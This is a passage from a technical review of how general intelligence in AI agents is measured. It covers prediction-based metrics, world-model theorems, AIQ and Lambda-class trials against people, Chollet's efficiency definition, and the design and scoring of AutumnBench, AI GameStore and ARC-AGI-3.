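which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The agent earns 1 − H for each prediction. If a sensor has three possible readings and one of them is certain to occur, an agent that gives each a probability of 1/3 earns 0.35. An agent that gives the right reading a probability of 0.9 earns 0.77.

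Gamez adds up these values over all the situations the agent can tell apart. He then multiplies the sum by the ratio of the predictions' compressed length to their uncompressed length, so that an agent gets little credit for predicting something monotonous. When he combines results from several environments, he applies another factor to prevent double counting. Two nearly identical environments that each contribute 10 count as about 10 together, not 20.

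The compression factor can give random guessing a higher score than correct prediction. Suppose a light is always on. An agent that always predicts "on" is always right, but if its predictions compress to 1% of their length, it scores only 0.01 per prediction. An agent that predicts "on" or "off" by tossing a coin is right half the time, and its predictions hardly compress, so it scores about 0.5 per prediction. Gamez notes that guessing gets some credit under his formula and suggests subtracting the score a random prediction would get, which would help here.

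He calls the total crystallised intelligence, meaning what the agent can already predict, and calls the total's rate of change fluid intelligence. An expert with nothing left to learn would then have a fluid intelligence of 0, the same as an agent that cannot learn.

Gamez tried the measure on a simple program in several mazes. Four sensors detected whether the current square and the squares ahead, left and right contained a wall, a reward or nothing. The program could turn left or right or try to jump forward. It predicted its next readings from what had happened before in the same circumstances, and gave every reading equal probability if it had no such experience. To find the true probabilities, Gamez switched off the program's learning and had it try every movement in every position. He then switched learning back on and plotted both kinds of intelligence as the program explored.

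The experiment shows that the measure can be calculated in real time for a small system. It did not compare agents of known ability, so it provides no evidence that the measure ranks agents correctly.

Gamez also admits that a program could inflate its score by creating thousands of internal counters and predicting that each will go up by one. He suggests giving less weight to internal states with little connection to the environment. Deciding which states to count is harder. In a brain, they could be the activity of single neurons, groups of neurons or electromagnetic waves, and someone has to decide which of them are predictions. Legg and Hutter's framework avoids this problem because it uses only what the agent does.

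### When prediction and control come apart

Some environments are easy to predict but impossible to control. Suppose eight lights circle the ceiling of a planetarium, each at its own constant speed, and the agent cannot affect them. A prediction test could still distinguish an agent that has worked out all eight speeds from one that has worked out only two. If the tester rewards correct forecasts, this becomes an ordinary passive environment, so tests based on rewards can also measure prediction.

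Planning is harder to measure with a prediction test. A Rubik's cube is completely predictable, because each turn always rearranges the pieces in the same way. Someone could learn in an afternoon to predict the effect of every turn and still not know how to solve the cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements. The tester could ask for a different prediction, such as the fewest turns needed to solve the cube from a given arrangement, but prediction would then be sufficient only because answering the question requires planning.

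Conversely, an agent can sometimes succeed while predicting almost nothing. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example with two situations that look the same but require different actions. Suppose an agent has to leave two rooms in turn that look identical. Button A opens the first, button B opens the second, and the wrong button does nothing. An agent that always presses the same button gets stuck. An agent that presses at random eventually gets out with probability 1, and does so within ten presses 98.9% of the time, without knowing anything about the rooms.

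An agent that understood the rooms would need two presses, while the random agent needs four on average. A test that only records whether the agent got out will barely distinguish the two. A limit of two presses, or a small penalty for each press, would make the score depend more on understanding the rooms.

### What a capable agent must know

Random pressing works for one particular goal, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned to predict that environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for anything from a video generator to a model of how an environment changes. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to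 a given next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can observe the full state. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a set of such sequences, any one of which the agent can complete. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

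The proof uses the agent's choices to reveal what it knows. Suppose a lever sometimes jams. The tester gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the left button now, and then have the lever work at most k times in the next 100 pulls;
- press the right button now, and then have the lever work more than k times.

A competent agent chooses the more likely alternative, so its first press shows which one that is. The tester repeats the question with different values of k. If the agent switches from right to left at about k = 70, the lever must work about 70% of the time. The same procedure can recover every probability in the environment, with an error of at most

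√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and about 0.033 with 501. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the limit with 51 subgoals is about 0.007, seven times the event's probability, so a capable agent could treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it optimizes only for the next step. It can get the best immediate result by learning which button works more often, without learning how often either one works. In the original button game, every press is a separate one-step task, so even a perfect score would not show that the agent could predict the consequences of a longer plan.

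An agent violates the theorem's standard of competence if it fails completely at even one goal, so Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents that fell short of that standard. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

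The original theorem covers only deterministic agents in fully observable environments. Cifuentes extends it to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2, and to environments with hidden states. His result holds even if every state looks the same. The goals refer to the hidden states and have no time limit, so moving at random is the best strategy after the first choice, and only that choice requires knowledge. The result would be false if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because an agent could then be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics. Cifuentes expects that a penalty for taking too long might also make it false.

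Both papers support the view that prediction is necessary for general competence, but they do not show that it is sufficient. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a good world model could still fail because it plans badly, like the person with the Rubik's cube. They claim that the agent's behaviour contains the information in its model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem concerns an agent that is already competent in one environment, and does not cover how the agent learned or how quickly it would learn another.

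### Exploring before the question

An agent that only has to predict what it will see next may never learn how its environment works. In Hibbard's game, a predictor that always guesses 0 is right in every round against an evader that copies it, but it never discovers that the evader would also copy a guess of 1. To test whether an agent understands its environment, a tester has to ask about events the agent has not encountered.

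*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this principle. The agent explores an environment without rewards for as long as it chooses and can reset it at any time. It knows what type of question will follow but not the question itself. It then has to act in a modified version of the environment or pursue a goal in the original, and its score depends only on what it does there. Unlike Gamez's measure, the test therefore doesn't require the tester to decide which of the agent's internal states are predictions.

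Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 environments on grids of coloured cells, including simulations of plant growth and a version of the game Nim. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. Each environment comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts covered up and chooses what belongs in the last picture from six options.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes during the session, and the agent has to report the first step at which this shows. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
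- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer reset.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five language models, all since superseded, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that people did better than all five models in every environment and on every type of task. The more expensive models did consistently better than the cheaper ones in only 25 of the 43 environments.

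However, the comparison favours people. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, whereas each model had a single attempt. Masked-frame prediction and planning are scored 0 or 1, so the human score for a problem can be 1 even if only five of the 20 people succeed and the average is 0.25. But the models had unlimited time for each step, while the environment kept moving for the people. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and it may differ for newer models.

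The records of how people and models explored are more informative. People used about an eighth of their distinct actions on resets and another eighth on waiting to see what would happen, while no model used more than 7% on the two combined. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before it. The similarity between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64, where 1 means identical sequences, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were running experiments, repeating a sequence to see whether it had the same effect, but note that they have not shown that this caused people's better scores.

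Models also often kept using the rules they had inferred during exploration, even after noticing that the test contradicted them. A test limited to predicting the next item in a fixed series would miss much of this, because the test-taker never has to decide what evidence to collect.

AutumnBench loses some of the generality that rewards were meant to provide. People learned the type of task from a tutorial, and models were given a written description, but neither would work for a chimpanzee. A tester could first use rewards to train an animal on similar tasks, but the animal's score would then also depend on how well it had understood the training.

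## Trials of universal tests on programs and people

A mathematician can prove that an environment class is balanced or reward-sensitive, but only a trial can show whether the test ranks agents in a plausible order, whether another researcher gets the same scores, and whether the test separates test-takers whose abilities clearly differ. In 2011, two groups built working tests and tried them, one on six programs and the other on twenty people and one program. All the programs were simple by today's standards, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about the environments.

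### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to estimate universal intelligence with a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoid having to compute Kolmogorov complexity by drawing programs instead of environments. If a tester picks bits at random until they form a complete program, a program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so short programs automatically appear more often. The estimate is then a plain average,

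AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ), summed over N sampled programs,

where V̂(π, pᵢ) is the result of agent π in a single session with program pᵢ.

This saves a lot of computation. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. The drawback is that the tester learns only the length of one program that produces an environment, not how complex the environment is.

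Legg and Veness used BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller, as their reference machine. Its eight one-character instructions move a pointer along a tape of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output and repeat a block of code. At each step, an environment's program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions from an input tape, and it writes a reward and an observation to an output tape. Legg and Veness added an instruction that puts a random symbol in a cell, so that environments could involve chance.

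The standard version has five symbols, 0 to 4, and therefore five actions, with rewards from −100 to 100. A very simple environment consists of a comma, which reads the agent's action, and a full stop, which writes it out as the reward. Action 4 then always earns 100 and action 0 always loses 100, so the agent only has to find the best of the five actions.

Legg and Veness drop Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward because a tester cannot know whether a random program will respect it. They use sessions of fixed length and count early and late rewards equally. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, as in the symmetric machines that Alexander and Hutter later described. The random agent therefore has an AIQ of 0.

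Legg and Veness use random programs as environments, but discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computation steps to respond, has no instruction to read, or has no instruction to write. They also delete pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus.

These filters do not guarantee that an agent's actions matter. The slides *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) give `[+.>]-,#` as an example of an environment program. Its only write instruction, the full stop, is inside a loop that the machine skips if the current cell contains 0. If every cell starts at 0 at each step, the program never writes a reward, and all agents get the same result. It would still pass the filter because it contains both kinds of instruction.

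Such environments contribute nothing to an agent's score once the tester averages over both signs, so they waste testing time and lower the highest score an agent can reach. An AIQ of 50 may be much closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. Vadinský lists the gap between the theoretical and achievable maximum as one of the problems in interpreting AIQ scores.

Tiny programs dominate the sample less than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's objection to universal intelligence might suggest. Legg and Veness's version of BF has ten symbols, including the random instruction and the end-of-program mark. If all ten are equally likely, a particular program that is one symbol longer is a tenth as likely, but there are nine times as many programs of that length, so the total probability of each length falls by only 10% per symbol. After filtering, almost 40% of their programs had ten symbols or fewer,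 and a significant share had 20 or more.

But a long program can do something trivial, so the environments are less varied than these lengths suggest. Legg and Veness looked at individual programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, and they could not understand many of those with about 30.

### Six programs take the test

Legg and Veness compared the following agents.

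| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | picks every action with equal probability |
| Freq | usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | uses basic Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each situation |
| Q(λ) | uses Q-learning that also credits earlier actions for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
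| MC-AIXI | approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Each agent's reported score is its best from many settings. Each test used 10,000 programs, except the tests of MC-AIXI, which was too slow to run on that many. In sessions of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order shown in the table, with MC-AIXI first and Random last. Shorter sessions lowered every learner's score but left the ranking unchanged, except that MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, lost its lead. Attempts to make it score as well in short sessions failed.

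Legg and Veness expected this order, but the AIXI approximation's top place is only weak evidence that the test is correct. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence by definition, so a good approximation of it should do well on a good approximation of that measure. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct, only confirm that the theory behaves as expected when approximated.

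They also varied the power of a single agent, MC-AIXI, which scored higher when it simulated more futures before acting. Letting its model use more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. Varying one agent is a better check of the test than comparing different agents, because a program that plans more thoroughly but is otherwise identical should score higher on any reasonable test.

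A precise AIQ estimate takes many interactions, such as a billion for 10,000 programs run for 100,000 steps each. Legg and Veness reduced the error by grouping programs according to length and other features, then sampling most from the groups where results varied most. They still weighted each group by its true share of programs. When they tested HLQ(λ), this method cut the share of sampled programs with at most ten symbols from almost 40% to 20% and favoured programs with 20 to 40 symbols. The shortest programs seem to provide relatively little information about an agent, even though they carry a lot of weight in its score.

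### Repeating the AIQ test

Vadinský ran the test again with newly generated programs. The table gives his best score for each agent minus the original score, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
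| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents ranked in the same order as before. In the longest sessions, four of the five scored about one point lower. This uniform drop probably comes from the new sample of programs, which may have given slightly lower rewards. The larger differences for MC-AIXI are harder to interpret because Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used.

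He therefore tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI. In sessions of 100,000 steps, the worst group averaged about 27 and the best about 52. Versions that looked only one step ahead averaged 40, while those that looked further averaged 49, so the environments seem to reward planning. The spread also shows that an AIQ describes a program with particular settings, and that a poorly tuned agent can look far less capable than it is.

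Legg and Veness tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of five, and reported that agents learned more slowly with more symbols but that the results were otherwise similar. Swapping the order of reward and observation on the tape made no real difference either. Vadinský, however, found that the number of symbols did affect the ranking. Scores fell as the number of actions grew, except for Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell the most.

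He suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-symbol version too closely. If so, retuning the agents might restore the order. If not, even a small change to the reference machine can reorder ordinary agents, without the rigged machines that Leike and Hutter constructed. Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine and were somewhat encouraged that their first choice worked. Tests on variations of BF can't establish how the agents would rank on a different language.

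Giving the agents longer observations hardly changed any scores except MC-AIXI's. Vadinský lists the role of observations as an open question. In the environment where the reward equals the agent's own action, observations are useless, and Freq can do as well as any other learner. If many sampled environments are like this, the test measures how quickly an agent finds a good action more than how well it uses its observations.

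Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and its settings. He also finds limited differences between agents and suspects the test is not yet complex enough.

*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two methods that train neural networks by trial and error, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum as Q-learning, a method from 1989. The three differed greatly in short sessions, where Q-learning started from a higher level and Proximal Policy Optimisation learned faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient. The similar maximum could mean that the newer methods have no advantage in small environments, or that all three are close to the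 highest score the test allows.

### Twenty people against Q-learning

The AIQ test is far too long for people. At four seconds per action, a billion steps would take about 127 years. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues used a simplified version of the Lambda class to build a test that takes a person a little over 20 minutes.

Insa-Cabrera's team had already checked that the class had its intended formal properties. According to Insa-Cabrera, the team now wanted to find out whether the results were coherent and whether two kinds of test-taker differed as expected.

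Each test consisted of seven environments, one of each size from 3 to 9 cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together lasted 350. A random procedure determined where each action led from each cell. Good, the object that leaves positive rewards, and Evil, the object that leaves negative ones, repeated a random sequence of moves and did not react to the test-taker. The test-taker could see every cell but did not know at first which object was Good.

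The human participants were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from one university department, aged between 20 and 50. They read short instructions and saw the cells as coloured squares on a screen. Neutral symbols stood for Good and Evil, because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil. The squares they could move to had thicker borders. An upward arrow in a green circle marked a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle marked a negative one.

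Insa-Cabrera and colleagues generated 20 tests and gave each one to a person and to Q-learning, so both faced the same environments. Q-learning received the contents of the cells as a description of its situation, and the reward as a number.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

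Both did better than a random agent, which would average 0, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Higher scores were possible, since the follower in the team's 2012 experiments, which could identify the Good object from the start, averaged just above 0.5 when alone.

The number of cells had no significant effect on the scores. This may be because larger spaces came with longer sessions, which gave test-takers more time to learn. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed and taking the length of the result. One sequence of 26 moves compressed to 19 characters. More complex sequences led to lower rewards for both people and Q-learning, but this measure accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's results and 20% in Q-learning's. It ignores the layout of the space, and compression is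 a crude measure for such short sequences.

The relation was also less consistent for people. It was significant for Q-learning at every size of space, but for people only in spaces with three or six cells. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest this is because people remember earlier environments, whereas Q-learning started each one from scratch.

They do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude that the scores fail to represent the real difference between it and a person. In their view, the test is not general enough. The result also reminds them of Sanghi and Dowe's program that answers IQ questions. A test can work for comparing test-takers of one kind and still fail to place two kinds on a common scale.

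Checking a test this way assumes beforehand that people are more intelligent than the program. A researcher who rejected every test that people don't win would end up measuring resemblance to people. The assumption seems safe here, because the Q-learning program only kept a table of estimated values for actions, and people can do many things that such a program cannot.

### Small samples and simple environments

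The trial had only twenty people, who each completed seven short sessions. More participants of the same kind might have revealed a small human advantage over Q-learning, but probably not a large one, because the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning.

Longer sessions might not help people either. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that Q-learning usually needs many steps to reach its best performance, so extra time could raise its score more than people's. People also found some of the more complex sequences very difficult.

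A better defence is that the comparison favoured Q-learning. The researchers chose its settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 random environments each, with 10,000 steps per environment. The program therefore had 4 billion steps of trials in this kind of environment before a test of 350 steps, while the people had no such trials. An untuned program might have scored lower.

The environments were also very simple, with at most nine cells and two objects that never reacted to anything. Legg and Veness suspect that Q-learning did well because random, repetitive patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also object that the environments did not come from a universal programming language, so the test differs greatly from universal intelligence.

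More complex environments might distinguish people from Q-learning, but the weighting makes them rare. In the team's scheme for generating spaces, each extra cell halves the probability, so about half of all spaces would have only two cells and fewer than one in 200 would have nine. The test used one space of each size from three to nine cells, so it already contained larger spaces than the scheme would normally produce.

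Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think the problem probably comes from the distribution of environments. Simple patterns get most of the weight, and even the complex environments rarely contain anything that interacts richly with the test-taker. They call for more weight on environments that react, involve social abilities or let an agent build on what it has learned. The team proposed one response, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, in the same year.

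### Why the formal conditions were not enough

In a balanced environment, random behaviour earns an average reward of 0. In a reward-sensitive environment, an agent's choices continue to affect its reward. These properties do not determine which abilities lead to good choices, or whether a set of environments requires many abilities or only one.

Suppose a test consists entirely of lists of 200 random digits, with each list repeated over and over. The test-taker guesses the next digit, and gets 1 for a correct guess and −1/9 for a wrong one. A random guesser is right a tenth of the time and averages 1/10 − (9/10 × 1/9) = 0, so the environments are balanced. They are also reward-sensitive, because every guess can change the reward, and they discriminate between people with good and poor memories. But a program that records the list and plays it back will make no mistakes from the second round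 on, and will easily beat a brilliant mathematician.

The prototype may have had a milder form of this defect. Each environment had new connections and a new sequence of moves, so people had little chance to apply what they had learned in one environment to the next, and Q-learning lost little by starting afresh each time. A test could measure this kind of transfer by giving several environments a common rule and comparing scores in the first and the last.

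Neither trial shows whether a better choice of environments would put people and programs on a common scale. The AIQ test has a more general class of environments but no human scores for comparison. No one appears to have published results for current language models on either test. A full AIQ score requires a billion responses, which would take about 32 years of computing time at one second each, although many sessions could run in parallel. Recent comparisons between people and language models use environments that people designed, such as those in AutumnBench and the interactive ARC-AGI games.

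## Prior knowledge, novelty and comparison with humans

The Q-learning program that matched people in the 2011 trial had gone through billions of tuning steps in similar environments, while the people had no such training. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a score doesn't show intelligence unless the tester has controlled for advantages like this. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is useful for many other things. But a chess program's developers may have written the skill into it, and then its play shows their intelligence rather than its own.

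Developers can make a program skilled by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by giving it almost unlimited practice. Chollet imagines a program that only stores situations with an action for each, and responds to a new situation by repeating the action stored with the most similar one. With enough practice data, it could master any video game, but it would be almost helpless in a situation unlike those it had stored. He gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

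An environment can therefore be a good test for one agent and useless for another. Dota 2 shows how fast an adult learns if they have never played anything like it, but it shows almost nothing about how fast OpenAI Five learns. Unlike balance and reward-sensitivity, novelty depends on which agent is being tested.

### Skill in proportion to knowledge

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Each task contributes roughly

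skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. The three quantities other than skill are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Prior knowledge is the fraction that the system's initial state already supplies.
- Experience is the fraction that practice supplies. If a system has to see the same lesson twice before it learns anything, the lesson counts twice.
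- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing when one has both the system's initial state and the simplest program that would have been perfect in practice.

Suppose the shortest adequate program is 100 bits long, and four systems all reach the same skill, which we count as 1.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick beginner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 |
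| Slow beginner, who needs every lesson twice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4/1.0 = 0.40 |
| Expert | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill alone would give all four the same score.

This definition treats simplicity differently than universal intelligence does. Legg and Hutter want to reward an agent that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because 10 follows from the simplest rule. In Chollet's formula, a task contributes nothing if the simplest program that fits the practice also works in the test, because its generalisation difficulty is then 0. Taken literally, the formula would exclude the C-test, where the right answer is always the simplest continuation.

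Chollet's reason is that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than the shortest summary of the past. Suppose a learner knows that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". "True if above 0" is about the simplest rule that fits, but it gives the wrong answer if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both examples and gives each new number the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly. If −0.1 were false, the simple rule would be right and the longer program wrong, so the example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that it usually does.

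Nobody can compute these program lengths, and nobody can list everything a large language model knows. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and building tests on what humans know at birth or very soon after. He takes his list from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology:

- Objects move as connected wholes, continue to exist, and affect each other by contact.
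- Some objects are agents that pursue goals, and do so efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside of things.

The tasks should not require words, learned symbols such as arrows, or games that people practise, such as chess. A system with less than the core knowledge the tasks assume would be at a disadvantage, and a system with more should not take the test. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate.

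### Generating games or collecting them

To rule out practised skills, a tester needs a steady supply of environments that the test-taker has not practised. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed drawing games at random from a game description language, a notation for writing game rules. Games that run quickly and have short descriptions would come up most often. The agent would get a fixed amount of time for each game and decide when to stop learning and start the scored part, so it could explore first without losing reward.

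Schaul and colleagues want the language to cover many kinds of game, describe each briefly, and produce few that are trivial or impossible. They expect these aims to conflict to some extent. Noughts and crosses takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition, but only six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. The choice of language therefore determines how often each game appears, just as the choice of reference machine determines the weights in universal intelligence.

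Proponents of testing with random games answer the objection that most such games are meaningless by saying that trivial and impossible games don't change the ranking. These games still take up testing time, however, as do the giveaway environments in the banana example.

A more serious weakness of a fixed generator is that developers who have the language can generate as many practice games as they like, enough for even a program that only looks up similar situations to cover most of what the language can produce. Each test game would then be a new example of a familiar kind. Chollet raises this objection to tests that generate their items with a fixed program, and prefers items that people make by hand. He also suggests that testers could secretly write variants of a known game with different rules, then measure how much practice an agent that has mastered the original needs for each variant.

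Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, propose using the games people make for each other. They argue that people design games as miniatures of real activities, so the full range of human games exercises the abilities people need in life. A random generator would mostly produce games that nobody would build or enjoy.

For a first version, the researchers collected about 7,500 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam and narrowed them down to 100. A language model rewrote each as a short game with keyboard controls and a score, and a person tried it and asked for corrections. The researchers then gave the games to 106 people, who each played ten of them for two minutes, and to seven models from 2025, all since superseded. The games paused every second to give the models time to respond. The best model scored 8.5 overall, where 100 is the median human score. The models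 did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game worked.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the averaging method. Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean and raised any score below 1 to 1. Under this rule, a model that matched the median person's score of 100 in 60 games and made no progress in the other 40 would score 100^0.6 ≈ 16, whereas its ordinary average would be about 60. The models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games, which sharply lowered their overall scores.

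Popular games also make it hard to control for prior knowledge. Ying and colleagues adapted games with at least 10,000 reviews, and people who compared the adaptations with the originals rated the game mechanics as very similar (about 86 out of 100). Although 90% of the adaptations are private, and a model cannot have trained on a game created after its training, it may have read guides to the originals, and human participants may have played them.

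### How ARC-AGI-3 environments are made

The ARC-AGI tests follow Chollet's recommendations more closely. ARC-AGI-1, which he published with his 2019 paper, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and must work out the transformation and apply it to another grid. Chollet criticised this format because real problem-solving often involves trying something and learning from the result. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a later test that allows this by using interactive games.

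Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some or all of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Designers have to follow these rules:

- A game may rely only on core knowledge (objects, geometry, simple physics and agents). It contains no letters, numerals or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go".
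- The player gets no instructions and has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning.
- Every game has several mechanics. A game with a single idea that merely gets bigger does not qualify.
- The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels become harder by combining what the player has already learned.
- A person must be able to finish the game in about 20 minutes.

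These rules control for knowledge of particular facts better than for experience with games in general. Someone who has played video games for years knows from experience, not innately, that coloured blocks may be controllable, that a shrinking bar may be a time limit, and that reaching a certain place may complete a level. To work out the unstated goal, a player also has to know that games are for winning. Models receive a prompt to that effect, and human participants earned $5 for every game they solved.

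### Checks for novelty and luck

Designers avoid similarities with existing video games, and the foundation also has a test for whether two of its own games are different enough. Under this test, two games are probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined.

This threshold is much more lenient than it sounds, and two games could share most of their logic and still pass. Suppose the shortest solution programs for two games have 300 and 500 lines. A program that solves both needs at least 500 lines, which is more than half of the combined 800. If the separate programs are the shortest possible, the test can flag two games only when one program is a shortest solution to both. Real solution programs are rarely that short, so the test can still flag a pair where one general method replaces two long lists of moves.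 The test compares the games only with each other, so it does not measure how much they differ from a model's training data.

Other checks test whether luck is enough to beat a level. A program that plays at random for up to 50,000 steps should not beat any level. In a run of 1,000,000 steps, it must not beat any level after the tutorial. Another run of the same length serves mainly to find crashes and other faults, such as inconsistent hidden states.

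The foundation also maps each level as a graph, in which every state is a point and every action is an arrow to the next state. States that look the same but differ in something hidden get separate points. The foundation can use this graph to calculate or estimate a random player's chance of winning. This chance must be no higher than 1 in 10,000, although tutorial levels may be easier. In the first level of the public game ls20, it is exactly 1 in 355.

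The graph can identify levels that random runs miss. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a run of 1,000,000 steps contains 10,000 attempts. If a random player wins a level once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 37% chance of never winning that level during the run.

A level that random play almost never beats can still be a bad test. If winning required one arbitrary sequence of six presses on five keys, a random player would find it once in 15,625 (5⁶) attempts, but intelligence would not help. To guard against this, ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them independently finish every level on their first encounter. If people regularly solve a level that random play almost never beats, the level must contain clues to its solution.

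The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore applies to the testers as a group. A typical person may not solve every game, since eight of the ten testers may have failed a given game.

### Scoring by number of actions

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs in each level, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. The human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. An agent that takes a actions scores

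(h/a)²,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an agent matches the baseline in level 1, takes twice as many actions in levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 15%, although it has completed three of the five levels.

Counting actions penalises blind trial and error, which had been effective in a 2025 preview competition. The winning program, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and explored as widely as it could. It scored 12.58% on the hidden games with little apparent understanding of them.

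Because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared, the same improvement in efficiency adds more points close to human level. An agent that cuts its actions from five times the human number to four times gains about 2 points in a level, while one that cuts them from twice the human number to the same number gains 75. A sudden rise in scores may therefore reflect steadier progress in efficiency.

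To save money, the foundation also stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions in a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because such a slow solution would earn less than 4% for that level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so if the cutoff ends the run, an agent that needs six times the baseline in level 1 scores 0. Without the cutoff, the same agent would score about 94% if it matched people in every later level.

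This system does not count thinking, however long it takes. An agent that considers thousands of possible moves before making one uses a single action. Chollet's paper lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things an intelligent system might minimise, and an agent can be efficient in actions but inefficient in all of these.

### What the interface contributes

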